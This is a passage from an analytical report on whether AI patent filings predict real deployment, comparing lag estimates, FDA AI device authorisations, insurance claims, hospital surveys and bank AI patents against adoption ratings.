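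Job adverts are an imperfect measure of a technology's use. In a check of 1,000 adverts, 91% of mentions of a technology described a task the employee would do. But adverts only cover vacancies, so a hospital whose existing radiologists start using new software may never advertise for that skill. Kalyani and colleagues warn that employers stop mentioning a technology once it becomes ordinary, and that adverts miss any jobs it removes. An insurer that automates claims handling, for example, might post fewer adverts as its use of AI grows.

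### Company patents and later sales

A more direct way to estimate the lag is to track when companies' sales rise after they file patents. *Patent applications and subsequent changes of performance* (Ernst, 2001) did this for 50 German machine tool manufacturers between 1984 and 1992. National patent applications led to higher sales two to three years after the priority year. European applications, which tend to be for better inventions, led to a larger increase after three years.

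After subtracting the 18-month delay before publication, the usable lead would be 6 to 18 months for national applications and about 18 months for European ones. That is long enough to be useful to a competitor or an investor, but it leaves little time for a forecaster, who also has to find the patents and work out what they cover.

The estimate comes from one industry more than 30 years ago and measures company sales, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the patented product. Machine tools are physical goods that a factory has to design, build and sell. A software company can ship a product much faster, while a medical device maker may have to wait for a regulator. Applying the two-to-three-year figure to AI in hospitals or banks without checking it there would be a mistake.

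### From prototype to wide adoption

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, have by far the largest sample. They used OpenAI's GPT models to pick out technologies from 18 million Wikipedia titles, then asked a model for each technology's invention date, the year of the first working prototype, and its adoption date, the year it came into wide use among its target audience. That audience could be a whole population for the bicycle or a few chip factories for a specialised machine.

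For about 25,000 technologies invented between 1800 and 2010, the average lag before a technology came into use fell from 40–60 years in the nineteenth century to about 5 years recently. An AI model generated the dates from its training, and the team checked a small sample by hand and found it accurate. OpenAI funded the research.

The long decline is probably real, but the method exaggerates its recent part. The sample includes only technologies that are already widely used. A technology invented in 1900 could take a century to spread and still be included, but one invented in 2005 had to spread within about 20 years. Slower inventions from that year are missing, which lowers the recent average. The team left out inventions after 2010 to reduce this bias and saw no sudden drop at the end of the series, but the cut-off can't remove the bias entirely.

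Medical technologies took about 22% longer to come into use than other technologies invented around the same time. Software was only about 2% faster, which surprised the researchers. The study had no finance category. If the typical recent lag is 5 years, the lag would be about 6 years for medicine and 5 for software. But the year of invention explains only a quarter of the variation in lags, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

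Asirvatham and colleagues expect AI to spread quickly because recent technologies generally have, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Technologies that depend on academic research, cost a lot to develop or require businesses to reorganise took longer to spread than other technologies of the same period, and all three descriptions fit AI fairly well.

The table compares the three lag estimates and what would remain after the 18-month publication delay.

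| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Usable lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ernst | Priority year | Company sales rise | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 18 months |
| Asirvatham and colleagues | Working prototype | Wide use by target audience | About 5 years for recent technologies | About 3.5 years, if the company files when the prototype works |
| Kalyani and colleagues | Emergence year | Adverts spread evenly across the US | More than 50 years | Not comparable |

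The estimate by Asirvatham and colleagues comes closest to measuring what a forecaster would call deployment. However, the average covers only technologies that succeeded, so a forecaster could expect 3.5 years of warning only if they had correctly guessed that the technology would catch on.

### AI hiring and distance from research

Hunt and colleagues studied where AI hiring grew rather than how long it took. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones (areas where people live and work) and identified 31 AI "hotspots" that had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents by 2006, counting each paper once per author. They measured how quickly the AI share of job adverts grew in each zone between 2007 and 2019.

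Places farther from a hotspot were slower to start hiring. Each extra 200 km reduced the growth in AI's share of adverts over seven years by 0.016 percentage points, or 17% of the median growth. The estimate controls for population, the zone's own AI research and its distance from large cities, among other things.

The effect came almost entirely from research papers. When Hunt and colleagues included distance to the nearest centre of AI papers and distance to the nearest centre of AI patents in the same calculation, the effect of papers was about three times as large, and the effect of patents was too small to distinguish from zero. Distance to a patent centre seemed to matter on its own, but mostly because patent centres and paper centres tend to be in the same places. Hunt and colleagues warn that studies using only patents may mistake the influence of papers for that of patents.

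Patents were at a disadvantage in this comparison because there were so few of them. The average commuting zone had 154 AI papers by 2006 but fewer than 6 AI patents, and 83% of zones had no AI patents. A test with more patents might find a clearer effect. Even so, forecasters who watch patents for signs of AI hiring should probably watch papers too, especially since papers are public as soon as they appear.

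The study found that AI's share of job adverts grew fastest in finance and insurance, by an average of 0.27 percentage points over seven years, compared with 0.21 in the information industry, which includes software publishing. The growth was concentrated in a few places, and the median commuting zone had none. Distance from a hotspot seemed to slow hiring in finance and insurance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that distance had no effect on the amount of growth.

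In education and health, which the data combine, distance had no clear effect on the amount of AI hiring, though greater distance made a zone somewhat less likely to see any growth over three years. Adverts for health jobs often ask for image processing, the AI skill closest to the heavily patented software that reads scans. Across all industries, the share of adverts asking for this skill did not grow between 2007 and 2019.

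## Medical devices: patents matched to authorisations

The economy-wide studies inferred use from job adverts, company sales or dates supplied by a language model. The record is better for medical devices because the FDA dates each authorisation and names the company. If a forecaster in 2021 had predicted from a firm's patent applications that it would release AI for heart scans, anyone could now check whether and when it did.

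Devices are also where patents should give the most warning. If they give little here, they probably give less in banking and insurance.

### The FDA's list in 2026

The FDA had listed 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the end of June 2026 (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, or about 35% a year. There were 181 in the first half of 2026, compared with 176 in the first half of 2025. The FDA adds some devices late, after it publishes the summaries of its decisions, so the newest figures are slightly truncated.

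The table sorts the entries by the FDA panel that led the review and by the route to market.

| Review panel | All entries | Share of list | By 510(k) | By De Novo or premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% | 1,212 | 18 |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% | 144 | 10 |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% | 69 | 4 |
| Anaesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% | 26 | 4 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 1.7% | 25 | 2 |
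| Haematology | 22 | 1.4% | 22 | 0 |
| Twelve other panels | 78 | 4.8% | 55 | 23 |
| Whole list | 1,614 | 100% | 1,553 | 61 |

One product can have several entries. Alshahrani estimates that the 1,614 entries represent 1,195 distinct devices. Aidoc, which makes software that flags urgent scans, has 35 entries for six product names. About a quarter of the entries (399) are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI inside, and seven large manufacturers hold 72% of those. A new model of CT scanner can count as an AI authorisation even if AI is a small part of it. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching its own documents for AI-related terms, so it will miss a device whose paperwork doesn't mention AI.

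Published totals for late 2025 differ by almost 200. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) reports 1,247 devices on the FDA list, downloaded in December 2025. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counts devices up to 5 December, using the FDA list and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counts 1,430 up to 30 December. Alshahrani's copy of the list, made in October 2026, has 1,433 entries dated up to the end of 2025.

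The FDA authorised about 28 AI devices a month in 2025, so a few weeks' difference in the cut-off can't explain the gap. Researchers probably used different versions of the FDA's list, which is updated irregularly. Anyone estimating growth from two studies' totals should first check which version of the list each one used.

### Do firms with more AI patents bring out more AI devices?

Shermatov and colleagues linked FDA records to patents, scientific papers and company accounts. They started with every firm that had at least one cleared device of any kind in radiology, cardiology or neurology, which together account for about 90% of AI devices. Their data cover 4,186 firms and 9,322 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 2012 to 2025.

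The sample includes makers of ordinary devices, so it contains firms that patented AI but never brought an AI device to market. A study that started from successful products would miss these firms. The sample still omits start-ups that patented AI but never got any device cleared, so it undercounts AI patents that were not followed by an AI device.

The model has three stages:

1. Research collaboration. For each firm and year, the researchers counted how many outside institutions, on average, co-wrote the firm's AI papers. They predicted this number from the firm's output of AI papers and its distance from the nearest centre of AI research.
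2. Device introduction. They then estimated the chance that the firm brought an AI device to market that year. The predictors were the collaboration figure from stage one and the number of AI patents the firm had applied for two years earlier. They also allowed for firm size, patenting of all kinds, country, industry and year.
3. Performance. Finally, they used the predicted chance of a device to explain the firm's productivity and profit margin.

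The second-stage result is the one that matters for forecasting. Shermatov and colleagues used the logarithm of the yearly count of AI patents, drawn from the most confident tier of the USPTO's AI Patent Dataset. The right-hand column below converts their estimates into the extra chance of an AI device for a firm with ten AI patents rather than none. This conversion assumes that they added one to each count before taking logs, as they did for other variables.

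| Firms | Estimate (standard error) | Significant at | Ten AI patents rather than none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 500 employees | 0.004 (0.002) | 5% | +1.0 percentage points |
| More than 500 employees | 0.005 (0.001) | 5% | +1.2 points |
| All | 0.002 (0.001) | 10% | +0.5 points |

Firms brought out an AI device in 4.8% of firm-years, so half a percentage point is an increase of about a tenth. The effect is positive but small, and more than half of the firm-years had no AI patents. It is also somewhat fragile, because when the researchers split collaboration by type of partner, the estimate for AI patents rose to 0.009 but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

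Collaboration was a much stronger predictor than patents. One more outside institution per AI paper raised the chance of a device by 3.1 percentage points across all firms, about six times the effect of ten patents. This fits Hunt and colleagues' finding that AI hiring followed centres of AI papers rather than AI patents.

Shermatov and colleagues chose the two-year lag in advance rather than estimating it, so their result doesn't show that devices typically arrive two years after filing. It does imply some usable lead time. Suppose a firm files a full application in mid-2020 and the FDA clears a device in mid-2022. If the application is the firm's first on the invention, it is published around the end of 2021, six months before clearance. If the firm filed a provisional application a year earlier, the full application is published at the end of 2020, 18 months before clearance.

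The patent counts behind the most recent devices are incomplete, because the AI Patent Dataset includes nothing published after 2023. The model relates devices from 2025 to applications filed in 2023, most of which were still unpublished when the dataset closed. Many of the 2022 applications relevant to devices from 2024 are missing for the same reason. Devices from 2024 and 2025 make up 570 entries on the FDA list, more than a third of the total. The model adjusts for each year's average shortfall but not for differences between firms, so the true effect of patents may well be larger than the estimate.

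The study also leaves out the hardest test, which is whether patents improve a forecast that simply expects last year's firms to bring out more devices. Firms that have brought out AI devices are likely to bring out more, as Aidoc's 35 entries suggest, but the model doesn't include past devices. The researchers also couldn't compare each firm with itself over time, because many firms appear in the data only once.

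### Patents as an instrument

Shermatov and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether AI devices make firms more productive. A simple comparison of firms can't show this, because a well-run firm might both get more devices cleared and be more productive. They therefore used AI patents as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of the event under study (here, a new AI device) and affects the outcome (here, productivity) only through that event. If AI patents meet these conditions, any link between them and productivity must come through devices.

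There are good reasons to doubt the condition. A firm can license its AI patents to others, or use the same methods in its factories or in products that aren't medical devices. One firm in the sample applied for 615 AI patents in a single year, and some firms have hundreds of thousands of employees, so these companies probably do much more than make medical devices. In the third stage, firms with more patents of all kinds relative to revenue were also more productive, both among small firms and in the full sample, even after the model allowed for AI devices. If patents in general affect productivity in some other way, AI patents probably do too.

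The size of the productivity effect adds to the doubt. Taken literally, the full-sample estimate of 1.6 means that a firm certain to introduce an AI device would be about five times as productive as one certain not to. Earlier studies cited by Shermatov and colleagues put the gain from product innovation at 6% to 18%. When Shermatov and colleagues estimated all three stages together, they got a more believable gain of 11% to 17% per device.

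The usual check on an instrument is to see whether a second one gives the same answer. That isn't possible for this step because AI patents are the only instrument, and the researchers would like to add others. They were able to check the two instruments for collaboration, and the results differed in the full sample by more than chance would explain.

This weakness concerns productivity and doesn't affect forecasting, which only requires that AI patents be followed by AI devices.

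### Linking one patent to one device

Shermatov and colleagues matched patents to authorisations by firm. If a company applies for an AI patent in 2020 and receives clearance for an AI device in 2022, their data connect the two even if the patent covers something else. Measuring how long a particular invention took to reach the market requires linking its patent to the device that uses it. The FDA publishes lists of the patents that cover approved drugs, but no such lists for devices.

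Even matching by firm loses information. Starting with 7,290 device applicants, Shermatov and colleagues found accounts for 5,652 companies. Alshahrani reduced 816 company names on the FDA's AI list to 559 corporate groups, partly by merging subsidiaries such as the branches of GE HealthCare. A patent may also belong to a parent company, or to a university that licensed it to the manufacturer.

Matching by content is harder because an FDA summary explains what a device does for patients, while a patent explains how the technology works, so the two share few words. *From Regulatory Approvals to Patents* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) measures this difficulty with a benchmark of 434 cardiovascular devices, 698,000 patents and 585 device–patent pairs that experts checked.

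Their system first translates the terms in both sets of documents into standard medical concepts. For each device, it then collects candidate patents using the company's name, similarity of meaning and shared concepts. A final model, trained with plausible but incorrect matches, ranks the candidates.

The system recovered at least 91.6% of the 585 verified pairs, so it missed at most about 49. That is good recall, but recall doesn't count false matches. The full database holds 6.8 million links, or almost ten for every patent in the pool. Few patents protect ten marketed devices, so many of the links are probably loose associations. The system would help narrow a search before an expert reads the patents, but a forecaster shouldn't calculate deployment lags from its raw output.

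The benchmark also starts from existing devices and looks back for their patents, which is easier than forecasting whether a patent will lead to a device. To estimate how often patents do, researchers would need to follow every patent in a set of AI patents from, say, 2018, including those that never led to a device.

### Similarity for the FDA, novelty for the patent office

A company that wants a 510(k) clearance has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. To get a patent, it has to show that its invention is new. Both claims can be true, since a new algorithm can do the same job as an old one without raising new safety questions. But the company has an incentive to stress the similarities in its 510(k) submission and the differences in its patent application, which makes the two documents still harder to match.

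The 510(k) route also weakens the link between patents and devices. It accounts for 96% of entries on the AI list and does not require a company to invent anything. Some of those companies surely invented something, but a firm can follow a competitor into the market with standard methods and no patent of its own.

In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request, the route for new kinds of device, for software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. The grant created a new product code, under which Alshahrani counted 85 later clearances from 27 groups of manufacturers. Patent counts might have helped someone predict the first device, but the later ones depended at least partly on it, because each could now claim to resemble a device on the market.

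De Novo grants may therefore be a useful early sign themselves. Of the 19 on the list from before 2023, 16 had led to later clearances under the same code. Grants are public as soon as the FDA decides, and a product already exists by then. However, there have been only 40, some of the later clearances went to the original company, and a grant comes long after the patent application.

### A forecast from 2023, checked

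In *Forecasting Artificial Intelligence Trends in Health Care* (2023), Benjamens, Dhunnoo and colleagues used patents to predict which medical specialties AI would affect next, to help regulators prepare. They collected 10,967 health-care AI patents published between January 2012 and July 2022, two thirds of them from the Chinese patent office. For each of 20 specialties, they listed related words and counted how often these appeared in the patents' abstracts.

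Radiology came first by a wide margin. The researchers also expected AI patents to focus on other fields that rely on images, such as ophthalmology, dentistry and emergency medicine. They thought there might be less AI in psychiatry and neurology, which depend more on interaction with patients.

The table compares their counts with the FDA list for specialties that have a matching review panel. It leaves out oncology and pulmonology, which have no panel of their own on the list.

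| Specialty | Mentions in patent abstracts, to 2022 | FDA authorisations, to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology | 1,160 | 1,230 |
| Ophthalmology | 454 | 10 |
| Surgery | 309 | 9 |
| Cardiology | 252 | 154 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 217 | 5 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 112 | 27 |
| Pathology | 87 | 10 |
| Neurology | 77 | 73 |
| Anaesthesiology | 72 | 30 |
| Dentistry | 41 | 7 |

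The forecast was right about radiology but poor for almost every other specialty. Ophthalmology ranked second in this table by patents but has only ten authorisations. Neurology ranked eighth by patents and has the third-highest number of authorisations, after its entries rose from six in 2020–2022 to 53 between January 2023 and June 2026. The rank correlation across the ten specialties is about 0.2, where 1 means the same order in both columns and 0 means no relationship.

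The prediction for psychiatry has held up so far. Golshani and Joseph found no authorisations under a psychiatry panel through 2025, and Alshahrani's list, which runs to June 2026, has none either. Golshani and Joseph caution that the FDA may have reviewed some mental health tools under other panels.

The comparison is rough, and some of the mismatch comes from how the categories are drawn. Of the 53 recent neurology entries, 21 are surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems, which might have counted as surgery in a patent search. Stroke software goes to the radiology panel rather than neurology. Benjamens and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists were subjective and that an abstract can mention a specialty without belonging to it. Chinese applicants, who dominate the patent data, may also have had no plans to sell in the United States.

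Even so, a forecaster who ignored patents would have done better. Radiology had 75.4% of all authorisations on the list before 2023 and 76.8% from January 2023 to June 2026, so a forecast of no change would have been off by only 1.4 percentage points. Cardiology was already a distant second. Patents added nothing to what regulators could have learned from the list about the leading specialties, and would have misled them about neurology.

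Some of the examples in the study also show that a published patent application can give little or no warning. In January 2022 the patent office published a Siemens application on detecting COVID-19 on X-rays, and the company was selling a package of such tools within months. IBM released the code for a method of reading pathology slides that same month, four months before its patent application became public.

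### From authorisation to use

An authorised device may not be used. The best evidence on use comes from insurance claims, because American doctors bill for services with standard codes and a few AI services have their own codes. *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI devices through U.S. insurance claims*, published in 2024, covered 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. It found only two kinds of AI device with more than 10,000 claims each, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease.

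Newer studies cover the period to the end of 2023. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 16 million adults with private insurance. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports on radiologists' claims to Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the consultancy Manatt, counts AI claims across all of Medicare.

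| Source | Patients | AI services billed, 2018 | AI services billed, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Privately insured adults | 335 | 6,939 |
| Morton | Medicare, radiologists only | 1,507 | 53,586 |
| Manatt | All Medicare | 4,135 | 157,956 |

Billing for AI services grew between twentyfold and fortyfold in five years, much faster than the FDA list, but from a tiny base. From 2018 to 2023, only 8,272 of the 16 million privately insured adults, about one in 1,900, had a billed AI service.

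Most of that use came from one kind of tool, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. It accounted for 75% of the AI services that Zhang and colleagues counted and 91% of the radiologists' AI services that Medicare paid for. The FDA list had 863 entries by the end of 2023, but a forecaster who had predicted all of them would still have known almost nothing about which tools doctors would bill for.

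Claims data also have large gaps. Zhang and colleagues could search for only 11 AI services, because most AI devices have no billing code. Their data also miss AI that is built into scanners. A code can be issued years after the product it covers, and most of the early codes date from 2021 or later. A claim may not represent routine use, either. Manatt found a jump in the third quarter of 2023 that may have come from a Mayo Clinic trial of AI for reading heart traces. Minnesota, where the clinic is based, had by far the most patients.

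One likely reason for the gap between authorisation and use is payment, as Medicare refused 68% of radiologists' AI claims in 2023. Another is a lack of evidence that the tools help patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of their 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three devices had a trial that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Because so few devices have registered trials, trial registrations, which are also public and dated, can't replace patents as an early sign for most devices.

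Hospital surveys give a much higher figure for use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, from a survey of 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025, that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. A hospital counts as a user if it has one tool in one department, so the figure can be high even if the software is used on few patients.

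A stricter definition of use gives lower numbers. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) counts only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into at least one area of work, which is close to deployment as defined here. In the 2024 survey, 33% of the not-for-profit hospitals that answered had done this for clinical AI. Among for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity firms, only 7% had, though just a quarter of that group answered. Part of the difference from the 2025 figures may be real growth, since the share of hospitals using generative AI more than doubled in that year.

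A forecast that hospitals will "use" imaging AI could therefore be right or wrong about the same hospitals, depending on which survey is used to check it. The hospital surveys also include many AI tools that never appear on the FDA list. The most common use in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, was software that writes up notes from conversations with patients. Much of this software falls outside device rules and so has no authorisation date to match against a patent.

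## Banks: patent holdings compared with AI in use

Researchers who study banks have no authorisation dates like those for medical devices, so they have to rely on indirect evidence of AI use, such as annual reports, investor calls and surveys. They know much more about which firms hold AI patents than about whether those firms use more AI.

### Which firms hold the patents

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators* (Timmerman, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares AI patenting by three types of firm from 2000 to 2020. The sample starts from Lerner and colleagues' list of firms that hold finance patents. Timmerman then used the USPTO's AI Patent Dataset, at the 86% cut-off, to find all of those firms' AI patents, including those unrelated to finance.

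For each type, the paper works out an AI patent rate, meaning the average number of AI patents per firm. It also uses two measures of concentration:

- The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so it reaches 10,000 if one firm holds every patent.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the firms. It is 0 if they all hold the same number of patents and close to 1 if one firm holds nearly all of them.

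The table converts Timmerman's estimates into ordinary units. The figures for 2000 are the starting points of fitted trend lines, not raw counts.

| Firm type | AI patent rate in 2000 (banks = 1) | Growth in rate per year | HHI in 2000 | Gini in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | 1 | 16% | 3,900 | 0.31 |
| Other financial firms, such as insurers and payment companies | 1 | 10% | 800 | 0.33 |
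| Nonfinancial companies, such as software firms and retailers | 3.7 | 3% | 450 | 0.61 |

Timmerman describes the nonfinancial companies' starting rate as 2.7 times higher than the banks' rate, which means 3.7 times as high. Banks then grew much faster. With t as the number of years since 2000, the fitted lines are:

- banks: log(rate) = 0.38 + 0.15 × t
- nonfinancial companies: log(rate) = 1.69 + 0.03 × t

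The lines cross when t is about 11, so on these estimates the average bank in the sample overtook the average nonfinancial company in about 2011. By 2020 the bank's rate would have been about three times as high. The crossing date is approximate, because straight lines are a crude description of 20 years of patenting and these explain only 43% of the variation. Nonfinancial companies still had far more AI patents in total, because there are many more of them.

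The sample contains only firms that already held finance patents. Large diversified banks, rather than regional ones, drove the growth, and no small banks appear as AI patent holders. The 16% growth rate therefore reflects a few very large institutions.

Of the three types of firm, banks have the highest concentration by HHI but the lowest by Gini coefficient. The HHI is sensitive to the number of firms, and there were few banks. A value of 3,900 is between what two and three equal-sized holders would produce. Among the many nonfinancial companies, no single firm had a dominant share, but a minority held most of the patents. The Gini coefficient rose over time for all three types, so patents became less evenly spread.

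More recent figures come from Evident, a company that sells AI benchmarking to banks and insurers. It attributes 75% of bank AI patents to three banks: Capital One, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. According to CFOtech's *US banks dominate AI patents as Europe falls behind* (2025), the data cover 1,516 AI patents that 21 large banks have filed since January 2023. Evident says its database covers 50 major banks, so more than half of them probably filed no AI patents in that period, though they very likely use AI.

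Evident also reports growth of 78% a year over the last decade. That compounds to a 320-fold increase, which is only possible if the count started close to zero. Evident benefits if banks think patents matter. Only its members can download the full database, so outsiders can't easily check which patents it counts as AI.

Because a few companies hold so many of the AI patents in banking, the industry trend mostly reflects filings by two or three of them. If Capital One filed half as often, the industry total would drop noticeably, even if every bank was using more AI. Timmerman notes that large portfolios help banks deter lawsuits, so legal strategy could also explain some of the growth.

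Capital One, the largest filer in Evident's ranking, is probably missing from the banks in Timmerman's Federal Reserve paper. Timmerman used a standard industry classification that puts consumer finance companies outside banking, and Capital One is usually classified as one. The five banks with the most AI patents in Timmerman's data also all have assets in the trillions of dollars, which Capital One did not have.

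### The AI that a bank's own filings miss

Most finance patents belong to companies that aren't banks. Lerner and colleagues found that technology, payments and other firms outside finance received 72% of US finance patents filed from 2000 to 2018, after weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it. Banks received 3%. When they instead weighted each patent by its stock market value, banks' share rose to 36% and the share of firms outside finance fell to 51%. Part of that difference may come from the size of the banks, since a small percentage rise in a huge company's share price is worth a lot of money.

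These companies sell much of what they invent to banks, and a bank's own patents don't show the AI it buys. The gap between the patents a bank holds and the AI it uses is probably widest for small banks. Timmerman expects them to turn to vendors because they can't afford the research, the patent filings or the lawsuits.

In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75% of financial firms said they already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Outside suppliers had provided about a third of the uses that firms reported, up from 17% two years earlier. The firms' own patent filings would miss that third even if they patented everything they built themselves.

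British banks patent very little of the AI they use. US banks file more than 85% of all bank AI patents, according to CFOtech's report of Evident's data, and the ten largest filers in Evident's ranking, listed by Banking Exchange, are all North American. Evident attributes this to more permissive patent rules and more patent lawsuits in the US, and to US banks' more organised process for collecting inventions. None of these reasons concerns how much AI a bank uses, so comparing countries by bank patents would wrongly suggest that British banks have barely started using AI.

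Some heavy users of AI choose not to file patents. Timmerman was surprised to find that other financial firms did not start with a higher patent rate than banks, and suggests that asset managers and hedge funds may be the reason. BlackRock, Fidelity, Bridgewater, Renaissance Technologies and Citadel are missing from the data. A trading algorithm loses its value once rivals can copy it, so these firms probably keep theirs secret.

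Patents also seem to understate banks' use of generative AI, the newest kind. By Evident's count, its share of bank AI patents rose from 6% to 17% in 2023, but more than half of the new AI uses that banks have disclosed since 2024 involve it. Banks have good reasons to publicise a chatbot and keep quiet about a credit model, so the disclosed uses exaggerate the gap. But a gap is also to be expected if banks mostly rent language models from technology companies.

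The location of filings is also a misleading guide to where banks use AI. Lerner and colleagues found that after the 2008 financial crisis, banks moved their innovation away from states with tight financial regulation, while payments and technology firms were drawn to high-tech regions. The San Francisco area gained finance patents and the New York area lost them. If a bank moves its engineers from New York to Texas, the address on its patents changes, but its New York branches may still use the same software.

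### The largest filers and ratings of AI adoption

Comparing patents with use requires a measure of AI use for each bank. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides one based on annual reports. US law forbids listed companies from making materially false statements in these reports, so they should contain less hype than press releases. The team extracted every paragraph with an AI-related keyword from each report between 2016 and 2025, then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate each company's adoption in each year on a scale of 1 to 5.

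| Rating | What the annual report describes | Banks with this rating for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No current use of AI, or AI only as a risk or something competitors do | 1 |
| 2 | Exploring AI or building the capacity to use it | 0 |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, with no emphasis on financial results | 11 |
| 4 | AI in production, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue | 1 |
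| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance, across the business | 0 |

Yu and colleagues label a rating of 3 the "pilot" phase, which is misleading here. The payments company Fiserv got a 3 for 2024 after reporting that it currently used AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention, which this report counts as deployment. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is largely whether the company ties its AI to money.

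The 13 banks in the table don't include several institutions that most people would call banks, such as Goldman Sachs and the Bank of New York Mellon (BNY), because the industry codes put them under "diversified financials". The next table adds six of them: Capital One, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three custody banks, which hold securities for other investors. It groups the 19 institutions by whether they are among Evident's ten largest filers of AI patents. The tenth filer, TD Bank, is Canadian and not in the S&P 500.

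| Rating for 2025 | Among the ten largest filers | Not among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | None | BNY |
| 4 | Capital One | Fifth Third, State Street |
| 3 | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, US Bank, Goldman Sachs, PNC | Citizens, Huntington, KeyCorp, Northern Trust, Regions, Truist |
| 2 | Morgan Stanley | None |
| 1 | None | M&T |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The large filers did not score higher than the other banks. Bank of America, one of the three banks that dominate the patent count, scored 3, while BNY, which is not among the top ten filers, got the only 5. The nine large filers averaged 0.2 lower than the other ten, but that difference is not meaningful between groups this small.

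BlackRock, one of the asset managers missing from Timmerman's patent data, scored 4 for 2025, higher than eight of the nine large filers.

The ratings also have serious problems. They measure what a company chose to write, and some of the year-to-year changes are hard to believe. Wells Fargo got a 3 every year from 2018 to 2021, a 1 for 2022 and a 3 again for 2023, but it is very unlikely to have stopped using AI for a year. JPMorgan Chase got a 1 for every year up to 2022, which would mean that it had no AI in use until 2023. Apple got a 1 for all ten years, despite selling phones with a voice assistant.

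Yu and colleagues checked their ratings against two outside sources. Average ratings by industry had a correlation of 0.76 with a US Census Bureau survey of AI use in 2023 and 2024, and 0.87 with 2025 payments data from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards. These are good results, but they only show that the method can distinguish between industries, such as software and utilities. They don't show whether it can distinguish between banks, and there is little to compare because 11 of the 13 banks have the same rating.

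Surveys have a similar weakness because their results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In October 2025, 10% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and by late April 2026 the figure was 19.8%. Some of the increase was real growth, but because the question changed, the two figures don't show that use nearly doubled in six months.

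The comparison of filers and ratings is therefore weak evidence. It showed no large difference in AI use between heavy filers and the rest, and it probably would have if one existed. But the rating scale gives most banks the same score, so it could easily hide a modest difference.

### Patents and what executives talk about

A study by Toss Insight, the research institute of the Korean financial company Toss, instead measured how often executives mention AI when they present results to investors. It compared the patents granted to 580 listed US technology and finance companies from 2016 to 2023 with their executives' remarks from 2016 to 2024. 전 (2026) reports the results in *AI 특허 1위와 발언 1위는 달랐다...토스인사이트, 美 580개사 분석*, a Korean news article.

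The study divided the companies into six fields, including banks and consumer finance, payments, and insurance. Payments was the only field in which the company with the most AI patents was also the one whose executives devoted the largest share of their remarks to AI.

This result is easy to overinterpret because it rests on one pair of companies per field, and two rankings can be closely related even when different companies top them. The time periods also differ. A patent granted in 2016 may go back to an application from 2012, while an executive talking in 2024 was probably thinking about language models. The researchers suggest that patents reflect what a company has built up over the years and that remarks reflect where it wants to go next. That seems plausible, and it would make patents the more backward-looking measure.

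The study also found that about half of the financial companies never mentioned AI in their 2024 results presentations, while most technology companies mentioned it. Annual reports give a different impression, as Yu and colleagues gave only 7.5% of the financial companies in the S&P 500 a 1 for 2024. The Korean sample probably includes many smaller companies, and a short presentation leaves out things that a long annual report covers. Still, a forecaster who took silence on earnings calls as a sign that a bank had no AI would often be wrong.

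Toss Insight left for later work the question of whether the plans executives described led to actual products. It recommends that anyone judging a company's AI check whether it has cut the time and cost of work or improved service, because neither patents nor executives' remarks can show this.

### Patents and firm-wide adoption as separate events

*AI Innovation and Bank Performance* (Ni, Nyhoff and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Financial Institutions* special issue of the Journal of Risk and Financial Management, measures AI patents and AI use separately, whereas most research on banks treats patents as a stand-in for use. It covers 31 large US commercial banks from 2015 to 2024, using patents to measure AI innovation and a second measure for whether a bank had adopted AI across the whole firm. It compares each bank with itself over time and removes changes that affected all banks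 in the same year.

Banks with more AI patents tended to have better-quality assets (mostly loans), but also higher operating costs and lower profits in the short run. They also tended to shrink their staff and branch networks. Firm-wide adoption of AI weakened the link between AI patents and poor profitability. Ni and colleagues interpret this as a "J-curve", in which a new technology costs money before the organisation adapts and starts to benefit.
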